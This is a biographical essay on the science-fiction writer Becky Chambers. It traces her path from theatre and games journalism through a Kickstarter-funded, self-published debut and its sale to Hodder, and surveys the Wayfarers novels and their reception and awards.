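# Becky Chambers: from theatre and freelance writing to award-winning science fiction

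## Theatre, technical writing and games journalism, before 2012

Becky Chambers (born 1985) is an American science-fiction writer. She is best known for the Wayfarers books, four novels set in the same future and published from 2014 to 2021, and for Monk and Robot, two novellas about a travelling tea monk and a robot. *Becky Chambers*, a biography from her British publisher Hodder, lists two Hugo Awards and a Locus Award, and names *As You Wake, Break the Shell*, the first half of a two-book story, as her latest novel.

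Readers vote for some science-fiction prizes, and judges decide others. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, a yearly gathering that anyone can join for a fee, nominate and vote for the Hugo Awards, the best known of these prizes. Readers choose the Locus Awards in an annual poll run by Locus, the field's trade magazine. Panels of judges decide the Arthur C. Clarke Award, for a science-fiction novel published in Britain, and the Kitschies, a younger British prize for speculative fiction with a Golden Tentacle for debuts and a Red Tentacle for novels. Judges also decide the Women's Prize for Fiction, a general literary prize. The difference matters to an unknown writer because a book needs many readers to win a vote, but a few judges can choose one that hardly anybody has bought.

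### From space science to the box office

Chambers grew up outside Los Angeles in a family where nearly everyone had studied or worked in science or engineering. Her father was an aerospace engineer. Her mother teaches high school astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, and advises the Jet Propulsion Laboratory on education. In 2021, Chambers told the journalist Andrew Liptak in *Space belongs to you* that neither parent worked for NASA directly, but both were on the fringes of its work. Her parents also introduced her to science fiction. She remembers sitting between them at about three years old, watching *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and passing a tub of ice cream back and forth.

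Chambers thought about becoming a scientist. In *Becky Chambers*, a December 2018 Locus interview that is the fullest account of her early working life, she said she was interested in too many things to specialise and had no patience for the repetition in laboratory work. At 18 she moved north to study theatre at the University of San Francisco, where she divided her time between acting and technical theatre. She liked building sets in the workshop as much as being on stage.

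At university, Chambers also first met people who did not take spaceflight for granted. A friend asked her why anyone should care about space when there were so many problems on Earth. Chambers told Liptak that the question unsettled her, and that she tried to work out how much of her enthusiasm would remain if she set her upbringing aside. She was still keen on space afterward, but now wanted to persuade people who were not. She returns to the question in her later novellas.

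She then worked in theatre for years, including several running box offices. After work, her colleagues went to one-act festivals and openings at other theatres, or met to work on their plays, while Chambers went home to watch *Star Trek* and play video games. She told *Locus* that she eventually decided to take this preference seriously and leave theatre to write science fiction, because theatres were not putting on the stories she cared about most.

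Chambers gave that explanation after publishing three novels, and may have simplified it in hindsight. She did not mention pay or prospects, which are common reasons for leaving the theatre. But her articles from 2011 onwards support what she said about her tastes. They are full of *Star Trek* jokes and references to long hours at the console, and she signed several of them as "a freelance writer and a full-time geek".

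Between theatre and writing, Chambers briefly tended bar while she tried to decide what to do next. She then set out to write full-time, which meant freelancing, with technical writing to pay the bills. She had always been good with computers and found technical writing a natural fit; she described it to Locus as translating "engineer-speak into normal human-speak". She told Liptak that her freelance jobs were mostly content writing, the text that companies commission for their websites. That work dried up in 2012, which led her to Kickstarter.

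### Learning to write without lessons

Chambers never studied writing or took a creative-writing class, but she had been writing since childhood. She could read before she started school, and her teachers let her sit at the back of the room, where she read and often wrote stories. Her mother read her *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* at bedtime. In an autobiography she wrote for school at nine, she said she planned to write books when she grew up.

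Her first real writing practice came from fan fiction. In a 2016 Cultured Vultures interview, *Becky Chambers, Author of The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, she said she wrote a lot of it about *Sailor Moon*, a Japanese series about schoolgirls with magical powers. One piece survives, and she can barely get through two sentences of it. She also took part in "simming". *Becky Chambers*, an entry in the fan history wiki Fanlore, reproduces her explanation: each member of a group invents a character in an existing fictional universe, and they take turns writing the story, each as their own character. In a *Star Trek* group she played a starship's first officer.

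In Locus, Chambers compared fan fiction to training wheels, answering writers who look down on it for borrowing what beginners should learn to invent. A beginner can start with an existing character and world and concentrate on the rest, and the borrowed character tends to become less like the original anyway. Simming seems to be good training more specifically for her first novel, which is about a ship's crew of nine, because each writer has to keep one crew member's voice consistent while other people write the rest of the crew.

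Writing for publication went badly at first. She had no idea how a person became a novelist, so she read the biographies of authors she liked and noticed that many had begun with short stories. She reasonably concluded that she had to do the same, and lost a long time trying. Her own ideas needed more room than short stories allowed, and she has said that she is not built for the form. Her first rejection letter was for a story about a girl building a spaceship in a junkyard. She agrees with the editor who turned it down, but she kept the character and later wrote half a novel about her. Playwriting was the obvious outlet for someone in her job, but she wrote only a few sketches and plays-in-a-day, for fun.

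Chambers did manage to write scraps. One of the theatres that employed her was a long bus ride away, and before smartphones there was nothing to do on a bus but stare out of the window and make things up. She told Locus that she still uses boredom when she gets stuck, staying off the internet and sitting there until her brain starts producing stories again. In *How I Do It*, an early 2015 interview with Dan Holloway for the Alliance of Independent Authors, she said that she had written most of these early scenes while travelling, on buses, planes and trains and in airports. She kept them in a physical box full of notebooks and Post-it notes about one spaceship crew and the peoples they lived among.

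Chambers collected scraps in a box for years before she did anything with them. She told Liptak that she started at 20, which would be 2005 or 2006, and that she decided to use the material about a year before her 2012 Kickstarter. Sci-Fi Fantasy Network reports that she collected scraps for "a good seven years" before she sat down to write the book properly, but the dates she gave Liptak suggest five or six.

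Her training in theatre seems to have been part of why she delayed starting the book. She told Holloway that anyone who formally studies a storytelling medium has the three-act structure, driven by conflict, drilled into them and learns to treat anything else as a mistake. Her scraps were conversations between people who lived and worked together, with no three-act structure, and she could not see how they might add up to anything. She told Liptak more bluntly that for a number of years she could have started the book but did not, because no planets blew up in it and she thought it was not a real science-fiction novel.

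### The Mary Sue and Tor.com

By the summer of 2011 Chambers was writing about video games for The Mary Sue, a geek culture website with a largely female readership. SF Encyclopedia's *Chambers, Becky* describes her as the site's video-game columnist, and by 2013 her pieces were appearing weekly. She was later also its weekend editor. Her articles are chatty and full of jokes, but most make an argument, and the one she returned to most often was about how games treat women.

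On 23 August 2011 The Mary Sue published Chambers's essay on Commander Shepard, the hero of the *Mass Effect* games. Players can make Shepard a man or a woman and can redesign the face. BioWare, the series' studio, had decided to put a female Shepard on the box of the third game and asked fans to vote on her appearance. Fans quarrelled over her hair. Chambers said that she did not care about the hair but was bothered that there was a contest at all, since BioWare had picked the standard male Shepard without asking anybody and nobody had minded. She attributed the anger to the years, in some cases decades, that women had spent hoping for fair treatment from games, which had made an official female Shepard a kind of mascot for their place among players.

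She tested the idea by imagining the same vote for the male Shepard. A male friend had told her that he usually played women because he could not recognise himself in the aggressive strongmen that most designers offered. She asked, without answering, whether men would also have squabbled if fans had voted on the male Shepard's jaw and stubble and men had been told he represented them all. She declined to vote, but kept saving for the collector's edition.

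Chambers returned to *Mass Effect* a year later in a longer and more practical essay for The Mary Sue, *What Women Want (In Female Video Game Protagonists)*. In it, she responded one by one to questions from Shamus Young, a columnist at the games magazine The Escapist, about what women wanted from a female lead. The essay is undated, but *What Does a Heroine Look Like?* (2012), a post on Playing at Leadership, a University of Richmond blog about games and leadership, quoted it on 8 October 2012.

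Chambers judged female characters' costumes by whether they suited the job. A soldier should look like the rest of her squad, and someone running from zombies needs shoes she can run in. Chambers accepted sexy characters but objected to their being the norm. Her model was Chell, the heroine of the puzzle game *Portal*, who has no dialogue and no history. Players can still tell that Chell is brave, clever and persistent, and the camera never sexualizes her. Chambers took women's fondness for a character with so little detail as a sign of how few alternatives they had.

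She also pointed out a technical reason why the female Shepard is filmed with respect. BioWare animated each scene once, so the same shots had to work for a man or a woman. The studio used lingering camera angles for other women in the same games, whom it had designed as women from the start. She still wanted both kinds of heroine, because players can learn from a lead of either sex that anyone can be a hero, and from a lead written as a woman that women can be heroes.

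In the most revealing passage, about power fantasies, Chambers objected to games in which the heroine is the only woman on the battlefield and has to prove the doubters wrong. Overcoming prejudice was no fantasy for her, because she did a fair amount of it in ordinary life. She wanted "a world where those issues are gone", with a heroine who already has everyone's respect. She was writing a novel of her own that year.

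Young (2012) replied on his own site on 16 October in *What Women Want*. He called Chambers's answers illuminating, but passed on his readers' objection that women will all answer differently, so a lazy developer can point to the disagreement and change nothing. Young agreed that some developers would do this, but thought them a lost cause anyway, and was glad to see the subject discussed outside gender-studies departments. Chambers had already written that she hardly spoke for every woman who plays games, and had ended with a list of questions developers could ask about their own games, such as whether two minor female characters ever talk to each other.

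Chambers turned from designers to publishers in *In Which I Am Pretty Darn Sure That Most Gamers Are Fine*, an article for The Mary Sue that seems to date from the spring of 2013, judging by the games it discusses. A creative director had told an interviewer that several publishers refused his game because its lead was a woman and they believed such games don't sell. Chambers replied that the publishers had misunderstood why people buy games. Some players care most about the mechanics, the rules and systems of play, and will accept any hero whose abilities they like. Others care most about the story and dread a plot they have already seen a dozen times. Neither group has much reason to object to a heroine. Her figures were weaker than her reasoning, because the sales she cited were for *Tomb Raider* and *StarCraft*, which were already famous, and two-hour queues at a fan convention are poor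 evidence about the wider public. She acknowledged that the rest of her evidence came from a lifetime of playing games with men.

Chambers also wrote for Tor.com, a science-fiction site owned by the publisher Tor. Her essay *What the Astronaut Said*, published there on 11 October 2013, opens in her mother's classroom during a visit from an astronaut who had not yet been to space and had no date for going because the Space Shuttles no longer flew. Her mother introduced Chambers as a science-fiction writer, and Chambers, who had published no fiction, wanted to disappear. The astronaut told the two of them, "What you guys do gets us up there."

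Chambers built the essay's argument on that remark. NASA's budget was shrinking and private companies were moving in, so exploration needed public support, and she argued that fiction helps sustain it. Stories let people try out futures and spot the dangers in them. She wanted all kinds of stories, including ridiculous ones, and considered even failed drafts useful. Space had so far belonged to elites, first military and intellectual and now rich, and she thought stories could persuade everyone else that it was theirs too. This is a thin account of what moves public opinion, and a reader commented below the essay that Americans had enjoyed space travel on television without much supporting the real Apollo programme. But it also describes what she wanted her own fiction to do, and she was still telling Liptak much the same thing eight years later.

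The journalism ended soon afterwards. In the summer of 2014, The Mary Sue's *Our Own Becky Chambers Wrote A Sci-Fi Book!* announced her first novel and mentioned her "recent role" as weekend editor. By early 2015 she had told Holloway that she was recently retired from journalism. Favreau's *Becky Chambers on The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, a later interview for the site, introduced her as a former staff member. Her column had given her a small readership, and most of the people who paid for her to finish the novel already knew her from the column.

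## The Kickstarter, self-publication and the sale to Hodder, 2012 to 2015

In 2012 Chambers had most of a draft of her first novel, *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, and faced a few months without paid work. She told Cultured Vultures that she had to choose between dropping the book to look for jobs and finding a way to keep writing it. She turned to Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to creative projects in return for small rewards. The project's creator sets a target and a deadline, and gets nothing if the pledges fall short.

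### What the backers paid for

Chambers asked for $2,500 to work on the book part-time for two months. More than 50 people pledged a total of $2,810. Anyone who gave $500 would receive everything she ever published. When Holloway asked what that reward might look like in 50 years, Chambers hoped for a big stack of books and a lot of post office receipts.

Accounts differ on what the money bought. The reviewer James Kidd, in *Becky Chambers boldly goes on with her space odyssey*, lists a month of writing, a proofreader and a cover. The podcast Breaking the Glass Slipper describes it as "several months of solid writing". Chambers told Cultured Vultures that it paid for a couple of months to get the book finished, proofread and out to publishers. In The Mary Sue's *Author Becky Chambers Shares Her Sci-Fi Writing Secrets*, she said that she worked on the book in the mornings and did her freelance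 jobs in the afternoons until it was done. Her couple of months may well be the same as Kidd's month, since two months of half-days come to about one month of full ones. Several months of solid writing seems too high an estimate, because $2,810 spread over four months is only about $700 a month.

It is also doubtful that the Kickstarter paid for the cover. Chambers said in a 2016 interview with the Women's Prize that sales of her own edition had let her break even on the cover art, which she would not have needed to do if the backers had already paid for it. She also had no definite need for a cover in 2012. Gizmodo's *This Self-Published Novel Got An Award Nomination…And A New Publisher* reports that she raised the money to self-publish, but her campaign page gave a traditional publisher as her first choice and self-publishing as the fallback.

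She did not enjoy explaining why she needed the money. She told Holloway that with months of no work ahead, it was very hard not to feel like a failure, and that being candid about it in public made her feel vulnerable. She got past this by thinking about video-game campaigns, which often set aside part of their budget for an artist or a sound designer. She reasoned that she only wanted the means to "hire myself".

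The campaign also tested whether people wanted a novel in which neither plot nor conflict was the driving force. Chambers doubted that many did, and she decided beforehand that if the campaign failed she would put her effort into something else. Most of the backers already knew her journalism, she had advertised the campaign in her byline, and she doubted that she would have reached the target without those readers. The pledges are therefore better evidence of how much her regular readers liked her than of what strangers would buy. But the support of 50 people gave her enough reason to spend two more months on a book that she had been putting off for years.

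### An agent, some rejections and no editor

Chambers told her backers at the end of February 2013 that the book was finished. Revising it and trying to sell it took more than another year.

She admitted to Holloway that she never hired an editor. She read and revised the first draft alone, then gave it to about ten test readers. Some were writers and editors she had worked with, some were science-fiction fans, and the rest were close friends she knew would be frank. They agreed surprisingly often about what worked and what didn't. A literary agent then took her on and suggested a few cuts and a couple of new scenes, all of which she thought were right. She rented a reading room at a university library for the last couple of months of editing to avoid distractions.

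The agent sent the book to publishers, who turned it down, and soon afterwards he changed jobs. Chambers has sometimes given the rejections and sometimes the agent's departure as her reason for self-publishing. The two accounts are compatible, since she had neither an offer nor an agent to keep looking for one.

Chambers had expected the novel to be a hard sell, but she refused to treat the rejections as a judgement on it. She told Holloway that an editor might have read a space opera the editor liked better an hour earlier, or might have a pathological fear of lizards and recoil from the book's reptilian species. There is some evidence for her view. Hodder asked for no changes when it bought the novel, so the earlier publishers had probably turned down a book very close to the one readers later bought.

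Chambers described self-publishing as "very positive and totally grueling". She had to learn it quickly, mostly from guides that other self-published authors had put online, often for free. She most enjoyed working with the cover artist, Christopher Doll, who asked her what the ship looked like and emailed her sketches. Her least favourite part was formatting the text for different e-book formats.

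The e-book went on sale in July 2014. On launch day, The Mary Sue reported that it was available from Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Smashwords, a distributor for self-published e-books, and that a paperback would follow later that month. Chambers's summary called the novel an "episodic tale", and Holloway identified "episodic" as the word most likely to have worried publishers. Chambers marketed the book with a link in her byline and an occasional tweet.

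She sold enough copies to pay for the cover art. She was proud of the book's small following and assumed it would go no further. After finishing the book, she had moved house and started a new job. She told The Mary Sue that she had barely begun to think about writing fiction again when a publisher approached her.

### The Kitschies shortlist

Somebody suggested that Chambers enter the novel for the Kitschies. She did not expect it to get past the first round, but saw no harm in trying. The prize suited her well. Glen Mehn, its new director, had posted a call for entries on the Black Science Fiction Society's website, explaining that the prize was free to enter and accepted self-published books, including those published only as e-books. The winner of the Golden Tentacle, for debuts, would receive £500 and a handmade trophy.

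On 13 February 2015 the Kitschies announced a Golden Tentacle shortlist that included *The Long Way*. The book was the first self-published novel on any of the prize's shortlists, as SF Encyclopedia records. The other four debuts, including one by Hanya Yanagihara, came from established publishers.

Gizmodo reported that Chambers's book was one of eight self-published entries among 198 submissions for the debut prize. However, Locus' *2014 Kitschies Shortlist* (2015) and the announcement in Reactor (then Tor.com) both give 198 as the total across all categories, which that year also included novels, cover art and digital fiction. The entries came from more than 40 publishers and imprints.

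Adam Roberts, a novelist and one of the five judges, told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that it made no real difference to the judges whether an author had self-published. They usually read without knowing about an author's reputation, reviews or buzz. One of the eight self-published entries was shortlisted, compared with 19 of all 198 entries, or about one in ten, across the four shortlists. That is consistent with Roberts's account, but with only eight books it proves very little. The five judges had, however, read and liked Chambers's novel, which hardly anybody had bought.

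It did not win. Locus' *2014 Kitschies Winners* (2015) gives the Golden Tentacle to *Viper Wine*, a historical novel by Hermione Eyre.

### How the book reached Hodder

The usual account is that the Kitschies shortlisting got Chambers her publisher. According to Gizmodo's September 2015 review, the novel went to Hodder & Stoughton in Britain and Harper Voyager in America after the nomination. *Voyager bringing Becky Chambers' The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* (2015), a post on the fantasy critic Aidan Moher's blog, also says that traditional publishers began to take notice after the Kitschies.

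Hodder almost certainly agreed its deal with Chambers before the shortlisting, though perhaps not long before. Niall Alexander reported on Tor.com that the editor Anne Perry announced the deal later on the same Friday on Hodderscape, Hodder's science-fiction blog. Perry said she was thrilled to hear of the shortlisting "so soon after agreeing the deal with Becky".

Perry had a reason to want that order known, because she had helped found the prize. But Chambers's account supports hers. Chambers told Cultured Vultures that a few months after she self-published, she got a call from someone she had met at the World Science Fiction Convention in London in August 2014. The caller turned out to be an editor at Hodder who wanted to publish the book. Chambers did not mention the Kitschies. The timing also makes the usual version unlikely. Hodder had a finished new cover ready within days of the shortlisting,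 and publishers rarely buy a book and design its jacket in less than a week.

It is less clear how Perry came to read the novel. Chambers put the deal down to "dumb luck more than anything". She told Holloway that she had met people who led her to other people, who read the book and shared it with others, but she did not name any of them.

Jared Shurin, a critic and editor, is an obvious candidate. In December 2014 he chose *The Long Way* for Tor.com's list of the year's best books, calling it "a joyous, optimistic space opera" that would restore the reader's faith in science fiction and in humanity. He also knew Perry well professionally. In *Shortlisted for The Kitschies Golden Tentacle Award (Debut)…!*, the novelist Anne Charnock (2014) names the two as the founders of both the Kitschies and the review blog Pornokitsch.

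Shurin was also connected to Chambers through Jurassic London, a small press that published her story "Chrysalis" in 2014. He co-founded the press, according to an episode of the University of Oxford's podcast *Narrative Futures* (2020). The story probably appeared in *Pandemonium Stocking Stuffer 2014*, a 28-page collection of very short tales about space, whose blurb mentions children setting off to explore the unknown. Chambers told Locus in 2018 that she had written all her published stories after her first book, each because she was invited to contribute to an anthology. So someone had probably approached her on the press's behalf by the end of 2014, and Shurin was praising a writer whom his own press published that year.

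Shurin may have given Perry the book, but neither Chambers nor Perry said so when they described the deal. Perry could instead have heard about it from Chambers at the convention, four months before Shurin's review, or from someone else in what was clearly a small circle. Chambers also didn't say who suggested that she enter the Kitschies.

It is fair to ask whether these overlaps helped the book onto the shortlist. Nine Worlds' *Anne Perry* (2013), a guest biography for a London fan convention, describes her as a science fiction editor at Hodder and a board member of the Kitschies. A year and a half later, the prize shortlisted a book she had just bought. But neither she nor Shurin was a judge. The judges were Roberts, Mehn, Kate Griffin, Frances Hardinge and Kim Curran, and their shortlist listed the book as self-published. People connected with the prize may have helped Chambers meet an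 editor, but that is different from helping her get shortlisted.

### The Hodder and Harper Voyager editions

Chambers had no agent when Perry approached her, and still had none in October 2016. She said in Hodder's announcement that she kept having to pinch herself, but that the book was very personal and she would not have sold it to just anyone. Hodder bought world rights and sent the text straight to be proofread and converted from American to British spelling and usage. Harper Voyager later converted it back for American readers.

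Hodder scheduled the e-book for 16 March 2015 and the hardback for 13 August, according to Aidan Moher's blog (2015). The e-book came out on time or nearly so, since Alexander (2015) told readers in *The Joy of the Journey*, a review dated 17 March, that they could already buy it. Moher was delighted with the new cover. He had thought Doll's earlier cover notable mainly for its enthusiasm.

Harper Voyager, an imprint of HarperCollins, announced its edition on 31 July 2015. Hodder held the world rights, so the American publisher presumably licensed the book from it. Kelly O'Connor, the assistant editor who acquired the novel, told Moher that the company had known about it for some time. The usual story about the Kitschies could be partly true of this edition, because it was announced more than five months after the shortlisting, but it is unclear from O'Connor's remark what first drew her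 attention to the book. Moher was disappointed that the new edition reused artwork from the self-published one. He attributed this to a tight schedule and to the fact that the edition would at first be only an e-book.

The date of that e-book is slightly uncertain. Moher gave it as 13 August 2015, the same day as Hodder's hardback. Commenters on the fan news site File 770 put it in July, and one cited the copyright page. The August date seems more likely, because on 31 July Moher still described the release as a few weeks away. The American paperback followed in July 2016 (Martini, 2016, *Adrienne Martini reviews Becky Chambers*).

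### Prizes in 2016 and after

The new editions brought the novel a second round of award nominations. In 2016 it made the longlist for the Women's Prize for Fiction and the shortlist for the Arthur C. Clarke Award. Chambers told the Women's Prize that the events of the past year still felt "bonkers". The British Fantasy Awards also nominated her as best newcomer that year, two years after she first published the book.

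The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Becky Chambers Chronology* lists the novel as self-published for these 2016 nominations as well as for the Kitschies. That is misleading, because Hodder had been selling it for a year by then. The database has no Hugo or Locus Award nomination for *The Long Way*, so the readers who vote for those prizes had not yet taken to Chambers in large numbers. The only win it records for the novel is Spain's Ignotus Award for best foreign novel, in 2019. The novel was also a finalist for Japan's Seiun Award for translated novels in 2020.

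## The Wayfarers novels and their reception, 2014 to 2021

After the sale to Hodder, somebody asked Chambers for a sequel. She told Liptak she knew from the start that she had nothing more for the crew of her first novel to do, and that continuing with them would have been "milking" it. She instead wrote about other people in the same setting, and did so again in the next two books. The four Wayfarers novels therefore share a future and a few links between characters, but hardly any plot.

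### The Galactic Commons

The books take place in the Galactic Commons, a society of many species spread across the Milky Way. Chambers described it to ActuSF (2017), a French science-fiction site, as "kind of like a galactic EU". Each species has its own territory and culture, but they share some basic laws, and trade and travel between them are easy. They disagree often, but mostly without violence.

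Humans are minor newcomers to the Commons, with little to offer it and unremarkable technology. They ruined the Earth, and many of them left in the Exodus Fleet, where their descendants still live. Others stayed in the solar system, including some who had settled on Mars. Chambers said in *Reverse Engineering the Future*, a 2018 Barnes & Noble interview, that her humans had eaten "an enormous dose of humble pie", and that she believed only this kind of humility would let the species make good long-term decisions.

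Chambers did not want humanity in the novels to have a single culture. One religious sect still lives on Earth by hunting and gathering, and rejects any technology beyond hand tools. In an interview with the magazine Strange Horizons, Chambers said the sect came out of the real argument over whether technology will solve the environmental crisis or people will have to scale back. She said she did not know the answer, but would prefer to keep the gadgets.

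By 2018 she had kept notes on all this in a private wiki for about 12 years. She usually starts an alien species from an animal that is not a primate, often an insect or a deep-sea creature, and imagines what a civilisation with its traits would be like. She writes about machines as she learned to in her years as a technical writer, concentrating on what a gadget does for its user, since most people do not know how their own devices work. In the first novel, a character explains wormholes at breakfast using porridge, a piece of fruit and a napkin.

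### The Wayfarer and its crew

*The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* (2014) is about the Wayfarer, an ugly, patched-up ship that makes wormholes for other ships to use. Rosemary Harper, a young woman from Mars, has spent her savings on a false identity and joins the ship as its clerk. Ashby, the captain, is a pacifist from the Exodus Fleet. His crew includes Sissix, an affectionate reptilian pilot, the technicians Kizzy and Jenks, and Corbin, a bad-tempered algae expert. Dr Chef, one of the last of his species, is both cook and doctor. Ohan, the navigator, is a "Sianat Pair", and the others refer to them in the plural. The ship's AI, Lovelace or Lovey, is named after the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Jenks is in love with her, and she would like a body.

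Ashby accepts a well-paid job opening a route to the planet of the Toremi, a hostile people whom the Commons is admitting as members. The journey there takes up most of the book and gives each crew member a turn as the focus. Rosemary seems at first to be the reader's guide, but the book soon moves on to other points of view. Chambers told Favreau that a single narrator would have given readers only one person's idea of how the galaxy works. Favreau noticed that the crew resolve one of their biggest conflicts by filing the right paperwork.

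### Lovelace in a body

Near the end of that novel, the Toremi attack the ship and damage Lovey so badly that her friends have to restart her. The AI who wakes up has Lovey's name but none of her memories. She leaves the ship in a "kit", the kind of artificial human body Lovey had wanted, although it is illegal to put an AI in one.

*A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016) begins there. SF Encyclopedia dates the book to 2015, but Linda Wilson, who reviewed *The Long Way* for Strange Horizons, was still looking forward to its publication in October 2016. The AI takes the name Sidra and moves in with Pepper, who repairs and trades technology, and Pepper's partner Blue, an artist. Sidra has to pass as human in public while working out whether she wants to be anything like one.

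Most of Sidra's difficulties come from having been built to run a ship. She expects to see through cameras in every room, but now has two eyes that face the same way. Her program also prevents her from lying, which is dangerous because her existence is a crime. She could have the program altered, but a mistake in the code that governs her behaviour might damage the person she is becoming. She is not sure she likes having a body, although Lovey had longed for one.

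Sidra's first friend of her own is Tak, a tattoo artist from a species with four sexes, who changes gender and once meant to be a historian. In a detailed review for Strange Horizons, M. L. Clark points out that the conversations about alien customs also move the story along. Sidra and Tak discuss how to tattoo scales or feathers, and the answer gives Sidra an idea for working around a fault in her own hardware. Learning about Tak's species also helps her befriend Tak as an equal. Tak then discovers that Sidra is an AI and has to reconsider what counts as a person.

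Alternate chapters go back to the childhood of Jane, a clone bred for factory labour. She first sees the outside world at ten, when an explosion breaks open a wall and she escapes into a scrapyard. Owl, the AI of an abandoned ship, helps her survive there, brings her up and teaches her to live as a person. Jane grows up to be Pepper, who is now teaching another AI to live as a person. Clark notes that *The Long Way* had told Pepper's past in a single paragraph and left out Owl.

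Jane comes from Chambers's first rejected story, and had already appeared in *The Long Way* as a private joke. Chambers no longer deletes anything she writes. She told Liptak that *A Closed and Common Orbit* taught her more than the other three books.

The book has two main points of view, is set in far fewer places than *The Long Way*, and has no threat of war. Its characters still argue about large questions. Shortly before the end, Pepper and Tak quarrel over whether a theft they are planning is right. Pepper says nobody has ever worked out how to make things better for everybody. Tak replies that this is why people have to keep talking to each other, and Pepper adds that they also have to listen.

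Chambers agreed when ActuSF asked whether she was rejecting determinism in characters such as Pepper, saying that people's pasts inform them but do not dictate where they go next. Sidra is a harder test of that belief, because somebody programmed her character in advance for a particular job. Chambers told Barnes & Noble that she works from a basic understanding of how code functions and cannot set aside her human experience. Sidra's troubles are therefore partly technical, but anyone who has felt wrong in their own body or had to hide what they were will recognise some of them.

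### The Exodus Fleet and a stop on Gora

*Record of a Spaceborn Few* (2018) stays in one place, the Exodus Fleet, which Chambers had mentioned throughout the earlier books. After so much travelling, she wanted to "just sit with one thing for a while". The novel follows several people on the old ships. Tessa, Ashby's sister, works in salvage and is raising two children. Isabel keeps the archives, Eyas cares for the dead, Kip is a bored teenager and Sawyer has just arrived. The fleet has served its purpose, since humans now have other worlds to live on. So many have left that those who remain must ask what the ships are for.

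Chambers invented the fleet's way of life by working backwards, asking what kind of society could have kept its ships from failing and its people from splitting into warring classes or factions. She considered only benign answers, acknowledging that a fleet might also have survived by darker means but saying that this was not her style. This limits the book as a thought experiment, because it shows how a decent society might last in space but not why it would do better than a brutal one.

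Chambers wanted no human characters in *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within* (2021), and told Liptak that she had "had it with humans". Several travellers are stranded at the Five-Hop One-Stop, a refuelling station on the lifeless planet Gora, after the satellites that control traffic crash. Pei, a cargo runner, is on her way to meet Ashby, her secret lover. Roveg is an exiled artist hoping to see his children, and Speaker is a trader whose people the Commons has treated badly. Ouloo runs the station with her child Tupo and tries to keep everyone comfortable.

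When Chambers wrote *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within*, she had in mind five days without electricity during California's 2019 wildfire season, when she could do nothing but sit in the cold and dark and notice how much she depended on machines. Many readers thought the novel was about the Covid-19 lockdowns. She finished it in the first months of the pandemic, with a deadline in June 2020, and was sure that the pandemic had affected it somehow.

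### Her case for quiet space opera

Chambers has explained many times why the Wayfarers books have so few battles, most fully to Strange Horizons. She enjoys stories with exploding planets, but thinks that if people only tell stories of war and conquest in space, they end up with a narrow view of the future. The books do include wars, but for most of her characters they are something on the news. Violence rarely reaches these characters and is shocking when it does, as it is for most people, who do not settle their problems with fists and guns.

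Chambers also suggested that space opera became so warlike because it grew out of fiction from the height of European and American colonialism, matured during the world wars, and then developed while real armed forces competed in the Space Race. After that, she thought, writers included battles out of habit and because battles are fun. She called this an off-the-cuff answer and said she did not know the literary history well enough to prove it. Her own books keep the usual empires and border wars but focus on the people who happen to live there.

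Chambers connects this to hope. She told Barnes & Noble that dystopias and "grimdark", fiction that is violent and pessimistic throughout, are a healthy way to express fear in a frightening time, but that people who see only hardship ahead have little reason to try to change it. "What I write is the stuff that happens after the struggle," she said. This is not really escapism, because the struggle did happen in her future history and Earth did not survive it.

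Chambers's reasons justify a novel without much fighting better than they justify one without much plot. Ordinary lives contain plenty of conflict, and a writer can build a tense story around a custody case or a failing business without any violence. Her preference for a looser structure is mostly a matter of taste, and she did not claim to have a thesis about it. She told Liptak that her books do not have "big, chewy plots", that she is excited by how people shape and depend on one another, and that a book can consist of people sitting and talking.

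### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers complained that events did not build, though few wanted more shooting. Niall Alexander, in *The Joy of the Journey*, wrote that the plot of *The Long Way* seems "almost an afterthought" and that the book is nearer to a soap opera in space than a proper space opera. He found it slow in places and wished that Chambers had developed the destination better, but still found it practically impossible to put down. Adam Roberts, who had helped to shortlist the book for the Kitschies, reviewed *A Closed and Common Orbit* for the Guardian in October 2016. He praised both novels for their complex characters and likability, but thought that the people in them tended to "pootle about" when they should have been advancing the larger plot.

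Wilson disagreed about *The Long Way*. She called it well plotted and naturally paced, and admired how much Chambers conveys through small things such as meals, soap and the curtains that Kizzy makes for Rosemary's cabin. She found Ashby less vivid than his crew, however, and the account of the Toremi less smooth than the rest. Alexander, who hardly noticed any plot, made a similar criticism of the Toremi. Both critics were least satisfied with the angry planet and its inhabitants, where Chambers was writing the most conventional space opera.

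Clark used *A Closed and Common Orbit* to make the strongest case for the small scale. No character in it saves a civilisation, and Pepper and Blue cannot even rescue the other clones on the planet they escaped from. Clark argued that it would be a mistake to judge the book's force by its galactic stakes, because Sidra and Jane each stand to lose everything they are. Clark seems right about this novel, and these personal stakes also suggest why it answers Roberts's objection better than the others do. Jane has to repair a ship or die in a scrapyard, and Sidra has to avoid discovery, so both have something definite to achieve, however long they spend talking.

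*Record of a Spaceborn Few* has less of that kind of pressure. *Hugo Spotlight* (2019), an appreciation on Tor.com, defended it on other grounds, arguing that readers have learned to expect novels to be mainly narrative and that Chambers offers another way to write one. This defence will not do much to satisfy readers who want a story, but it fairly describes what she was trying to do, and by 2019 many readers liked it.

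### Prizes for the later novels and the series

The Wayfarers novels won recognition early in France, where the first two together received the 2017 Prix Julia Verlanger, according to the official prize list of Utopiales, a festival in Nantes. BDFI, a French science fiction database, also lists Spain's Ignotus Award for *A Closed and Common Orbit* in 2021 and Germany's Kurd Lasswitz Prize for the translation of *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within* in 2023.

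Three of the four books were finalists for the Hugo Award for best novel, but none won. The Hugo Awards' *2017 Hugo Awards* lists *A Closed and Common Orbit* in fourth place, behind the winner, N. K. Jemisin's *The Obelisk Gate*. ActuSF's interviewer mistakenly attributed that nomination to *The Long Way*, which was never nominated for the award. *Record of a Spaceborn Few* came third in 2019. Worlds Without End's *2022 British Fantasy Awards Winners* (2022), a post that also covers that year's Hugos, lists *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within* among the finalists that lost to Arkady Martine's *A Desolation Called Peace*.

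Chambers won her first Hugo, Best Series for Wayfarers, in Dublin on 18 August 2019. According to The Hugo Awards' *Hugo Award Categories*, an eligible series must have at least three instalments and 240,000 words, with one instalment published in the qualifying year, and a series can win only once. Wayfarers reached three books with *Record of a Spaceborn Few* in 2018, so it won at its first opportunity.

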